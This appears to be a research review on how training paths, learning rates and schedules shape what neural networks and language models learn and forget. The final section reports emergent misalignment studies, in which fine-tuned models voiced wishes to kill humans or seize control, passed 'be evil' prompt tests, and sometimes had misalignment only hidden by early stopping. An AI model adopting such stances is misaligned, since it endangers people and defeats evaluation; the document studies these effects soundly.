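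Mutlu doesn't report H for pairs of networks that had the same task order but differed slightly at the start. This is an important control because Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that such pairs would also diverge. Some of the difference may therefore be what would occur between any two runs.

The shared training may also have had little power to remove the difference. With batches of 128, 50,000 updates amount to 128 passes over the 50,000 shared images. Without weight decay, a network would have changed little once it fitted these images almost perfectly, because its gradients would have been tiny. In the grokking experiments, by contrast, weight decay kept changing the networks after they had fitted their data.

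Mutlu also replaced ReLU units with leaky ones, which have a small slope for negative inputs and so still receive a gradient there. After 50,000 shared updates, H was 0.115 with leaky units and 0.155 with ordinary ones. It was lower with leaky units in all five pairs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Mutlu lowered the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.04 for this test because the leaky networks were unstable at 0.05. In the ordinary networks, H was also lower at 0.04 than at 0.05 (0.155 compared with 0.190). Training speed may therefore affect how long early training matters, but five pairs at each rate are too few to tell.

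### Sampling networks without training them

Some researchers argue that the path matters little because most weights that fit the data compute similar functions anyway. Suppose one draws a network's weights at random and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f. Among the networks one keeps, a function f that fits the training data S then has the probability

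P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. If random weights compute f with probability 10⁻⁶ and g with probability 10⁻⁹, and both fit the data, sampling finds f 1,000 times as often as g.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared these probabilities with how often training finds each function. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting weights and stopped each after its first pass through the training data with no errors. They counted two networks as computing the same function if they gave the same labels to a set of test examples. Direct sampling would have been far too slow, so they estimated its results with Gaussian processes, which approximate very wide networks.

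The two sets of probabilities agreed well for several architectures and data sets, and for Adam and other variants of SGD. The sampling probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude and were much higher for simple functions with few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that networks generalise well mainly because of this preference for simple functions, which exists before training, and that SGD adds only secondary effects. One effect related to speed was that changing the batch size changed how likely Adam was to find particular functions, though changing the learning rate could compensate. This agrees with the earlier evidence that batch size and learning rate matter mainly through their ratio. The earlier *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) also found close agreement between training and sampling, with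 possible exceptions.

Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that networks generalise well even without gradient training if their randomly drawn weights happen to give a low training loss. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes this result to the architecture. The result also appeared with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed for the study to have no preference for simple functions.

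Other researchers found that random sampling generalised poorly. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) suggest that the conflicting studies used different amounts of data. In the binary networks they examined, gradient training generalised better than sampling, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew. The training procedure may therefore matter most when data are scarce.

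Mingard and colleagues' result is weak evidence about individual runs, though Hubinger treats it as evidence of low path dependence. Training could find each function about as often as random sampling does even if changing a single weight changed which function a particular run found. Similarly, a fair die shows each number equally often even though every throw depends on tiny details of the hand's movement. The result does count against a large effect of training speed on how often each function appears.

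Mingard and colleagues' conclusion has limits. Their method treats two networks as identical if they agree on ordinary test examples, so it can't detect differences on unusual inputs. They also stopped training early, before slow effects such as grokking could appear. They chose wide networks, to which the Gaussian approximation applies, but such networks tend towards the lazy regime, in which the order of learning may matter less.

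### Whether large models converge

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their architectures, data and types of input differ. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If it is right, the details of early training should matter less as models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", although researchers disagree about what the models converge to.

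Some of the apparent trend may come from how researchers measure it. If they compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the highest score, two 12-layer models have 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that most of the increase in CKA with model size disappears after the correction for chance agreement from *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Neighbour overlap still increases, so larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are most similar to a given one, but not on how far apart they are.

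Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question the correction. They show that the way it handles the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so the overall structure of representations may still converge. They also found that, in independently trained models, the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement hold reliably across runs.

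Trained models can be similar for reasons other than training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, reports a CKA similarity of 0.612 for trained models and 0.864 for models with random weights. Training thus made the representations less alike, and the shared architecture explains part of the similarity that remained. The trained models agreed most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed, and in layers before the ones where they settled on an answer.

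The choice of measure can almost decide whether two representations count as similar. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that a measure that ignores enough differences will match nearly any two representations on a limited set of inputs, while one that requires equal distances will reject most pairs of models with different widths. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a task-based test instead, because similarity alone may only reflect chance correlations.

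Even if large models really do converge, that would be only indirect evidence about early training. Most of these studies compare models that differ in many ways, and none changes only the early part of training.

### Training language models again with a different seed

A more direct test is to repeat the training with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and how the data are shuffled. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size.

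Most runs had similar accuracy and encoded similar amounts of grammatical information at similar times, and statistics of their weights passed through the same phases at about the same steps. Two of the ten largest models were exceptions. Their loss spiked and they performed worse, and their weights began to deviate from the usual sequence of phases long before any problem was visible in their accuracy.

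Individual answers varied much more than average accuracy. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, probably because all the models were still choosing the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end, at step 143,000. With four equally common answers, c is 0.25, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on only 62.5% of the questions. Further training made each model more settled in its own answers but did not bring the models closer to each other.

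Small models have weak preferences on many questions, so some of this disagreement may be close to random. Differences in accuracy may also be partly random. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), 1,000 fine-tuning runs of the smaller version of BERT had test error rates with a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was only 0.21 points, so most of the variation came from the particular test questions used. For the larger version, the two standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of the variation came from real differences in quality between runs.

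In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. They then tested the models on unusual inputs, which were pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. The models' results on these pairs differed by more than chance in the choice of test questions can explain.

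| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| Shared words, different meaning | 5% | 55% |
| Only subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% |

Path dependence looks low on the ordinary examples, where any two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average, but the swapped sentences suggest that it was high. Many of the models had apparently learned the shortcut of saying that one sentence follows from another whenever its words appear in the other.

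According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the weights of models using the shortcut and of models that generalise better lie in separate loss basins. This makes it less likely that the differences on swapped sentences are just random variation around a single solution.

Neither van der Wal and colleagues nor McCoy and colleagues varied the learning rate. Their results show that training can reach several solutions that perform nearly equally well on ordinary data, but not whether training speed affects how common each one is.

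## Learning rates in language models and what fine-tuning overwrites

The 100 BERT models that handled swapped sentences so differently all started from the same pretrained weights and used the same learning rate. Changing the learning rate may also change how much of its earlier abilities a model keeps after fine-tuning. Severe loss of these abilities is called catastrophic forgetting. Rofin and colleagues tested whether the learning rate affects this loss when models fit the new data equally well.

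### Fine-tuning to the same loss at different rates

Their four language models were OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. The main data set was Anthropic-HH, which contains pairs of AI assistant replies with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. The models trained on the preferred replies. After 20 warmup steps the learning rate stayed constant, so the schedules differed only in the size of the rate. Each run continued until the loss on held-out conversations stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps. The researchers measured general ability by accuracy on six sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, which have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

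Every run lost some general ability, and higher learning rates were associated with more forgetting and larger principal angles at the same training loss.

Principal angles measure only how far the main directions of a representation have turned, so the researchers also checked with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal values into thousands of separate features. In Gemma 3, the distance between the base model's features and the fine-tuned model's rose almost exactly in step with the principal angle. At the same training loss, this distance was again larger for higher learning rates.

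Jitter could still explain the gap in general ability, because the faster of two runs with the same measured loss may be further along. The results on a second data set, Tülu 3, make that less likely. Most of the forgetting there happened at the very beginning, and general ability then stayed nearly constant while the loss kept falling, so a shift in the measured loss can't create much of a gap in ability. The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar to the others, so the gap between learning rates apparently remained.

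### Why larger steps cause more drift

The principal angles for different learning rates diverged within the first few steps, while the losses were still similar. Rofin and colleagues therefore measured the loss and the angle at points along the straight line between the weights before and after each of the first 100 steps. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance along the line, but the loss fell more and more slowly. Longer steps therefore cause more drift per unit of loss removed.

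A short calculation shows how this depends on the learning rate. Let G be the length of the gradient and h the curvature of the loss in its direction. One step of gradient descent moves the weights by ηG and lowers the loss by about

ηG²(1 − ½ηh)

If the drift is proportional to the distance moved, the drift per unit of loss removed is proportional to

1 / [G(1 − ½ηh)]

The distance the weights move per unit of loss reduction is 1.1/G for ηh = 0.2, 2/G for ηh = 1, and 10/G for ηh = 1.8. At ηh = 2, the stability limit, the step moves the weights without lowering the loss.

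In this formula η matters only through its product with h, so starting from a sharper point should have the same effect as raising the learning rate. The researchers found this pattern when they fine-tuned different pretraining checkpoints at the same learning rate. Later checkpoints, which they estimated to be sharper, overshot the lowest loss along a step more often, and their angles grew faster.

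The argument applies to single steps, and the drift from each step doesn't necessarily add up. In a valley with only one minimum, later steps would undo the overshoots, and fast and slow runs would end at the same point. Extra drift can remain only if some of it is in directions where the fine-tuning loss is flat, because nothing pushes the weights back along them. Large networks have many such directions, but these measurements don't show that the drift is in them.

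Gradient noise is another possible cause. It can slowly erase unused representations, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues, and it erases more at a higher learning rate. The comparison at equal loss doesn't separate this effect from overshooting.

### Forgetting in a diagonal network

Rofin and colleagues then reproduced the effect in a diagonal linear network with 100 inputs, where it is easy to see which features each task uses. The pretrained network used inputs 23 to 66 and the fine-tuning task depended on inputs 0 to 45, so inputs 46 to 66 mattered only for the old task. The fine-tuning set had fewer examples than the network had inputs, so many different coefficients could fit it.

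With small steps, minibatch SGD fitted the new examples and kept the coefficients close to their pretrained values. Large steps shrank the coefficients needed only for the old task. This agrees with Even and colleagues, who found that large SGD steps act like a smaller starting scale and so favour solutions that use few inputs. All runs reached nearly zero training loss, so this comparison is cleaner than the one in language models.

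The researchers also compared two runs with the same learning rate but different initial sharpness, measured here by the sum of the curvatures. The network that spent more time in sharp regions forgot more.

In this model, the true function for the new task doesn't use inputs 46 to 66. A network that keeps its old coefficients for those inputs fits the training examples but makes errors on new examples of the same task. A small step size may therefore protect old abilities but make the new one generalise less well.

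### Whether retention costs performance on the new task

The comparison by Rofin and colleagues can't show how large this downside is in language models, because it uses training loss to measure how well a model has learned the new task. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) measured test performance on both new and old tasks, with larger models.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to choose software tools and fill in their arguments. The training settings that scored best on this task caused severe forgetting. Training with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on a set of tests of older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 examples, so the 1.03-point difference is about one example.

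They also trained a model on chemistry questions and then on tool use. With a high learning rate and large batches in the second stage, the model reached 64.26% on tool use but forgot much of its chemistry. With a lower rate and smaller batches, it learned tool use and retained its chemistry.

Some researchers had blamed such forgetting on ordinary fine-tuning itself, because the model learns from answers it did not produce. Joshi and colleagues compared it with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model generates its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the correct ones. Self-distillation was less sensitive to the settings, but models trained this way also forgot a lot when the team chose the settings only for performance on the new task.

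These experiments always used two passes over the data, and the batch size often changed along with the learning rate. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of the rate as the matched-loss comparison does, but they suggest that the highest rates can improve performance on the new task very little while greatly reducing it elsewhere. According to Joshi and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2026) had already found that smaller rates reduce the damage to general abilities while keeping performance on the new task comparable.

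A lower learning rate doesn't always help. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that it gave worse results when Qwen3-14B-Base was fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The table gives the model's scores on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024), on following instructions (IFEval) and on giving helpful answers (part of TruthfulQA).

| Fine-tuning | Mathematics | Instructions | Helpful answers |
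|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 64.2% | 94.4% |
| Rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 44.3% | 54.3% | 79.3% |
| Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, one pass | 28.7% | 40.5% | 61.6% |
| Rate 1 × 10⁻⁵, two passes | 39.0% | 41.6% | 63.6% |

After one pass, the slower run had learned less mathematics and lost more of its other abilities. A second pass closed much of the gap in mathematics but hardly narrowed the gaps in other abilities. This may be because those abilities drop early in training and partly recover later. The slower run would then be at an earlier stage, since even after two passes its accumulated learning rate was only two fifths of the faster run's. This doesn't contradict the matched-loss result, because the runs weren't at the same loss. But lowering the learning rate in a short run of fixed length can make things worse.

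### The warmup-stable-decay schedule

Fine-tuning starts where pretraining ends, so the pretraining learning rate schedule may affect how much a model later forgets. For years, the standard choice was a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually over the whole run and requires developers to fix the run's length in advance. A warmup-stable-decay schedule instead keeps the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly at the end. Developers can extend the constant phase and start a decay whenever they want a finished model.

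The loss behaves oddly under this schedule. It stays above that of a cosine run throughout the constant phase, then falls sharply during the decay and often ends lower. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by comparing the loss to a valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. The simplest example is

L(x, y) = ½γx² − y

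where x is the position across the valley and y the position along the river. Each step of SGD moves y forward by η. Gradient noise of variance σ² keeps pushing x up the sides. If ηγ is small, the average loss after k steps from the river at y = 0 is about

−ηk + ¼ησ²

once the bouncing has reached its steady level. A high rate makes faster progress along the river but keeps the run higher above it. Lowering the rate removes most of the second term, and the loss then shows the progress that the run had already made.

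To test this picture, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. They took two checkpoints from the phase with a constant learning rate, 5 billion tokens apart, and measured the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the checkpoints lay on opposite sides of a valley. Along the line from the start of a learning rate decay to its end, the loss fell smoothly. Neither line had a loss barrier, so the decay apparently leads to a lower point in the same basin.

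That point can still differ in what the model has learned. Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep sides come from text that is hard to predict. They invented a language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. In a simple model with separate scores for each city, the sum of the curvatures for a city at the best fit is

1 − Σⱼ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. It is about 0.02 for a city where 99% of people are called Ken, and 0.9 for a city with ten equally common names.

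They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences in this language, with a constant or a decaying learning rate. The decaying run reached a lower overall loss and improved most on cities with varied names, but it did slightly worse than the constant run on cities where nearly everyone has the same name. The constant run's learning rates added up to a larger total, so it had presumably moved further along the river, where the model learns the predictable names. The schedule therefore affects how much a model improves on predictable and unpredictable text.

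In another experiment, closer to a matched-loss comparison, Wen and colleagues trained models with 600 million weights on 50 billion tokens, using either a cosine schedule or a variant of warmup-stable-decay. The two schedules gave similar validation losses. When training continued for another 50 billion tokens, the models that had spent most of the first half at a high learning rate did better, whichever schedule they followed in the second half. The researchers suspect that training for a long time at a low rate does hidden damage.

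### Sharpness and forgetting when the rate falls

Rofin and colleagues propose that this damage is an increase in sharpness, because lowering η raises the limit on sharpness, 2/η. They examined pretraining checkpoints of five language models. Calculating the sharpness, or largest curvature, of such models would take too much compute, so they estimated it by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to every weight and measuring how much the next-token predictions changed. In Pythia-14m, which is small enough for an exact calculation, this estimate closely followed the true sharpness.

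Two of the five models, SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights and Apertus with 8 billion, used a warmup-stable-decay learning rate schedule. Their estimated sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply when the rate began to fall.

The researchers then fine-tuned models from different pretraining checkpoints for 500 steps at fixed learning rates. For SmolLM3, forgetting suddenly increased at the point where pretraining had begun to lower the learning rate. The principal angles between the base and fine-tuned models rose at the same point. This suggests that more pretraining is not enough to make a model fragile, because the angles stayed constant throughout the long phase before the learning rate fell.

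Work on quantisation gives some indirect support. Quantisation rounds each weight slightly to store it in fewer bits. Rofin and colleagues report that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found in 2025 that the resulting errors grow when the learning rate decays. Rounding disturbs the weights somewhat like random noise, so one would expect larger errors if the decay made the models sharper.

All of this evidence is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. Developers often switch to more carefully selected data near the end of pretraining, so a change at that point could come from the data rather than the learning rate. In the paper's only direct test, the researchers continued pretraining SmolLM3 from step 3.8 million for 2,000 steps. One run kept the learning rate constant, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The predicted effect didn't appear, as estimated sharpness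 was similar in both runs and even seemed to fall slightly. The researchers suspect, plausibly, that the test was too short or that using different data from the original pretraining disturbed it.

### Longer pretraining and overtraining

The theory is meant to explain a finding by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a test of science questions. It performed only as well as a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

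All the checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so later ones had both seen more data and reached a lower rate. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15 to 90 million weights on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and lowered the rate to zero in every run. The same amount of random noise, or fine-tuning at the same learning rate, still raised the loss on pretraining text more in models pretrained on more tokens.

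A low final learning rate therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the experiment doesn't rule out a role for decay. A run 32 times as long spends about 32 times as many tokens at each low rate, so its sharpness has more time to rise.

Springer and colleagues also show how longer training could make a model fragile without any decay. They use the deep linear network that learns its modes one after another, starting with the strongest. It has two weight matrices of size d × d, and after training they add noise of variance γ² to every weight. Learning a mode of strength s removes s² from the loss. It also adds s to the sum of squared weights in each matrix. The noise affects the output in proportion to those sums, so the new mode adds 2dγ²s to the loss. The net change is

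(2dγ² − s)s

Learning a mode weaker than 2dγ² therefore makes the network worse when noise disturbs its weights, although it improves the undisturbed network. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, this applies to every mode weaker than 0.5. Training reaches the weak modes last, so after some point each additional mode makes the disturbed network worse.

The learning rate does not appear in this formula, and the network follows gradient flow during pretraining, so speed determines only when the harm begins. SmolLM3 fits this account less well, because its angles stayed constant for most of pretraining. Both mechanisms may operate, and which one matters more may depend on the model.

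In the small models, higher fine-tuning rates caused overtraining to appear after less pretraining. Lower rates delayed it, but the models then learned the new task less well. Springer and colleagues didn't observe overtraining in models with about 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas overtraining appeared in OLMo-1B at about 2,500, so larger models may need more data before they show it.

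### Pretraining without decay

Changing only the schedule and training from scratch is a better test of what decay does. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares a rate that stays constant after warmup with six decaying schedules, using the same data and number of steps at each of two model sizes, 1 and 8 billion weights. The table gives the best result among the decaying schedules separately for each measure. Scores before and after fine-tuning come from different tests, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

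| Weights | Pretraining schedule | Validation loss | Average score before fine-tuning | Average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | No decay | 2.431 | 58.0 | 54.4 |
| 1 billion | Best with decay | 2.360 | 59.7 | 54.1 |
| 8 billion | No decay | 2.119 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| 8 billion | Best with decay | 1.992 | 67.1 | 53.9 |

Models trained without learning rate decay had a higher pretraining loss but did better after fine-tuning. When the smaller model was trained on 2 trillion tokens, it scored 1.5 points lower without decay than with the best decaying schedule before fine-tuning, and 0.7 points higher afterwards.

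The researchers measured sharpness as the sum of the curvatures, which they estimated by random sampling. In the 1-billion-weight model, sharpness was about two to three times as high after decay as without it. Only the schedule differed, so this is much better evidence that decay raises sharpness than the timing in SmolLM3, even though the two studies measure sharpness differently.

It is less certain that sharpness explains the scores. Sharpness and the score after fine-tuning had a correlation of −0.709 across the seven schedules. With so few schedules, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

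The scores are also mainly evidence of how well a model adapts, and they don't show that the models without decay forgot less. Those models did better at following instructions and answering truthfully, but on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best decayed models were still ahead after fine-tuning, by 36.7 to 35.9 at the smaller size and by 43.7 to 42.7 at the larger.

The learning rates used for fine-tuning also differed. Yano and colleagues chose the rate that gave each model the best instruction following, which was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the models without decay and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for most of the decayed ones. The higher rates fit the theory, because a flatter model can take larger steps before training becomes unstable. But part of the advantage of the models without decay could come from the faster fine-tuning that flatness allows.

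Changing sharpness in other ways would help separate these effects. Rofin and colleagues report that Watts and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting by controlling sharpness during pretraining, which can be done, for example, with a higher learning rate or a shorter decay. They also recommend the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that doesn't harm performance on the new task.

Most of the evidence on forgetting and sharpness comes from models with 1 to 3 billion weights, which are small by current standards. The advantage of pretraining without decay was larger at 8 billion weights (1.1 points) than at 1 billion (0.3 points), so it doesn't obviously disappear with size. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the 0.3-point advantage could easily be chance.

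## Fine-tuning pace and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also undo safe behaviour that developers trained into a model earlier. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it was willing to kill humans and wanted to take over the world. They called this effect emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as teaching material.

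A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before would fit the same training examples as a broadly harmful model. The two are therefore different solutions, and the pace of fine-tuning might determine which one a network learns.

### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open-weight models. They wanted a broader test because, in the original study, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% were on 48 questions fixed in advance. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted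 them, I would". A model fine-tuned on secure code ended the friendship, while the same model fine-tuned on insecure code described shooting the person.

The open models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, in one pass of about 43 steps through 5,400 examples. Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the difference in score between a model trained on secure code and one trained on insecure code, so the measure excludes the damage that fine-tuning on any code would do.

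GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) had a statistically significant gap with both random seeds. Three others had a significant gap with only one of the two seeds.

To find out when the gap appeared, the researchers tested checkpoints throughout training. They called a checkpoint safe if its gap was not statistically significant, and looked for the last safe one in each affected run. They also measured how much of the task the model had learned by that checkpoint, as a share of the total drop in its code's security.

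| Model and seed | Task learned | Last safe step (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 93.3% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 75.1% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 96.6% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 87.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 98.5% | 36 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became detectable. Stopping early therefore looks like a remedy with little downside, since in five of the seven runs it would have reduced what the model learned by less than a tenth.

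However, a gap can be large without being significant. Llama-3.1-70B's other seed had a gap of 0.99, which just missed significance and so counted as no misalignment, while Qwen3-235B's gap of 1.02 counted as clear misalignment. Some "safe" checkpoints may therefore already be somewhat misaligned. The DeepSeek-V3.1 run with seed 100 is more convincing, because its gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then grew sharply.

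The table also doesn't compare models at the same training loss. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote fully insecure code by step 8 in one run, but its loss could have kept falling during the remaining 32 steps. The safe and misaligned checkpoints are stages of one run, much as a transformer can first learn in context and later stop during training.

### Whether early stopping prevents misalignment or hides it

Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether the early-stopped models were free of misalignment by giving them hostile instructions, such as to be evil. With that instruction, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1's completions were misaligned, compared with 36% for the version trained on secure code and 74% for the fully trained one. Stopping early had apparently prevented most of the shift toward misalignment.

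In Qwen3-235B, early stopping seems to have mainly hidden the misalignment. Under several hostile instructions, the early-stopped model gave 43–48% misaligned completions, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and well above the secure model's 21–27%. The broad tendency toward misalignment had evidently begun to form before it appeared in ordinary answers.

Early stopping worked less well when the researchers fine-tuned the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, except in one model that had none. No model had completed even three quarters of its fall in training loss by then. (The average was 38.6%, but this isn't comparable with the 93% for code, which measures the security of the model's code.)

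Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to the content of the data. Bad medical advice already involves harm to people, which is what the sentence test measures. A low score after medical training may therefore partly reflect the training task itself rather than unexpected generalization beyond it.

The medical models' truthfulness on unrelated questions is a cleaner test of whether misalignment spread. It fell in seven of the 12 models, usually late in training. In four of these, stopping early would have avoided the fall while keeping at least 90% of the reduction in loss.

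Early stopping could prevent a loss of truthfulness in 11 of the 13 affected runs on the code data. In the other two, truthfulness dropped when the model had learned almost none of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that a lower learning rate might lead such models to a narrower solution, which would be a case of training speed determining which solution a model learns. They didn't test this on those models.

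### The slow GPT-4o run

The GPT-4o experiment used a lower learning rate because OpenAI's fine-tuning service provided no intermediate checkpoints. At 0.03 times the original rate, the gap between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

The simplest explanation is that the slow run trained less. If both runs took the same number of steps, the slow run's learning rate, summed over all steps, was only 3% of the fast run's. Schreiber and Goldstein chose the low rate hoping that training would end before the late phase in which misalignment develops. If this explanation is right, lowering the learning rate had the same effect as stopping early.

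But if a lower rate only rescaled time, GPT-4o must have learned nearly the whole task in the first 3% of its original run. The quickest open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, was about 20% of the way through its run at its last safe checkpoint, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. GPT-4o's original learning rate may have been much higher than the task needed. Otherwise, the lower rate must have changed the course of training as well as its speed. The researchers had no loss curves to tell these possibilities apart, and they tried only one reduced rate.

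The size of the reduction is uncertain too. Elsewhere, the paper reports a gap of 13.4 percentage points for GPT-4o on the same test. If this gap is the same score on a different scale, it equals 1.34 points, and the slow run removed only 58% of the misalignment.

### Changing the schedule

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked directly for a learning-rate schedule that leads to a better-aligned solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, again with LoRA. Some runs used a cosine schedule, with or without restarts that raise the learning rate, and a warmup of 5, 30 or 80 steps out of about 300. Others used one of three cyclic schedules, in which the learning rate repeatedly rose and fell.

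If a schedule leads to a different solution, a run might have both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another run. For runs A and B with losses L and scores S, the researchers therefore calculated

Max Score Difference = the largest S_A − S_B among all pairs with L_A < L_B

The measure takes the largest of many differences, so chance alone can make it large. Zhang and colleagues checked this by varying the number of test questions. The table gives the results for alignment scores from 0 to 100.

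| Number of questions | Questions about harm | General user questions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 14.43 | 9.91 |
| 50 | 9.08 | 6.95 |
| 100 | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| 200 | – | 4.13 |
| 320 | 1.49 | – |

The apparent advantage of some schedules mostly disappeared as the number of questions grew. Between 24 and 200 general questions, the measured difference shrank by a factor of 2.4, to 4 points. Random differences between questions should shrink roughly with the square root of their number, which is a factor of 2.9 here. The remaining 4 points could still include a small real effect. On the 320 questions about harm, alignment instead closely followed training loss, with a correlation of 0.844.

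The null result doesn't show that schedules have no effect, because the measure doesn't count a run that is much better aligned at a slightly higher loss. If one run had a loss of 1.00 and an alignment score of 60, and another had a loss of 0.99 and a score of 30, the pair wouldn't count, even though such a small difference in loss could hardly explain a 30-point gap. Comparing whole curves would detect this case.

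The schedules were also quite similar. Zhang and colleagues show training curves for peak learning rates of 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, a threefold range, whereas the rate for GPT-4o was reduced 33-fold. Different cyclic schedules with the same peak gave nearly identical loss curves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Their experiment, with one model and one data set, shows that ordinary changes of schedule don't easily lead to a narrow solution in this setting, but it doesn't rule out that some learning rate would.

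### Learning rate and training algorithm at matched loss

A broader comparison, which the researcher Jason described on the forum LessWrong, supports the same conclusion. Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney trained Qwen3 models of four sizes, combining four training algorithms with four harmful data sets and two batch sizes. Learning rate and batch size seemed to affect alignment only through the final training loss, but models trained to the same loss with different algorithms still differed considerably in alignment. Across all runs, misalignment was about seven times as common with Lion, the worst algorithm, as with Muon, the best.

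This fits the time-rescaling argument, since optimizers differ in the relative speeds at which they move in different directions. Adam and Lion concentrated the LoRA update in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. Penalizing concentrated updates greatly improved alignment for Adam and Lion and barely raised training loss. With Adam, the penalty removed all misalignment from the insecure-code runs.

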